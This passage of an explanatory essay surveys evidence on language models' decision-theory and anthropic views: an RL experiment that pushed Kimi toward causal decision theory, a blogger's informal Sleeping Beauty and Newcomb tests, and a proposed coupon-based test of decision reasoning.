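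Training can also change which decision theory a model favours. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) describes an experiment in which the model Kimi K2.6 played against copies of itself. Each player earned 1 point if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, it earned 2 points and the other lost 1. The training reinforced answers that scored above their group's average and discouraged those that scored below it.

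In a large group where half the answers cooperate, a cooperating answer earns 0 on average and a defecting one earns 1. Training therefore favours defection, although the average score falls from 1/2 to 0 as defection spreads. The effect of this training carried over to abstract questions. Kimi became 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory, and it called cooperation with a twin irrational in 18 of 20 answers, compared with none before. On the attitude questions in DTBench, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way.

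The researchers simplified the set-up to make the effect easy to observe, and they don't know how large it would be in ordinary training. Still, the experiment shows that a model can acquire a view on an unresolved philosophical question as a by-product of learning to win points.

### Tests on Sleeping Beauty

There is less evidence about self-locating belief. In *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, a blogger asked seven models from early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, for their "personal" answers to Sleeping Beauty and Newcomb's problem. All seven said 1/3 and took one box. The blogger calls this an exploration, not a rigorous test, because they didn't repeat the questions thousands of times and their wording may have influenced the answers. Claude sometimes switched to the double-halfer view, with 55% confidence, after reading Ape in the Coat's arguments.

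The blogger then reduced the million-dollar prize in Newcomb's problem to $1,001, and two models, DeepSeek and Kimi, switched to taking both boxes. DeepSeek assumed that the predictor was right 99% of the time and calculated an expected payoff of $990.99 from one box and $1,010.01 from two. Grok got about the same figures and still took one box. The blogger regards models that don't switch as more principled, but an evidential decision theorist should switch too, unless the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. Grok's answer is harder to explain, because the model went against its own calculation.

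The answers also don't show what the models would pay for a coupon. If they combine a credence of 1/3 in heads with EDT, they will pay up to 80p and lose money to Briggs's bets. The blogger suspects that they are closer to functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed and Schwarz criticised. Offering a coupon at 75p could help distinguish these possibilities. A thirder who follows EDT would buy it, because she expects to gain about 8p from buying at every awakening, while an agent who adds up her winnings and follows the best advance plan would refuse, because she expects buying to lose her 12.5p.

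No published test appears to check whether a language model can learn to recast one problem as a decision and then do the same with an unfamiliar one. A simple version would show the model the coupon calculation and then give it the driving assistant's problem without mentioning Beauty or coins. A good answer would find the best plan and state that the plan depends on adding up the results. The test should also include cases like the lobster, where the odds are missing and the right response is to stop. A model that had only learned to imitate the coupon calculation would probably invent the odds and carry on.
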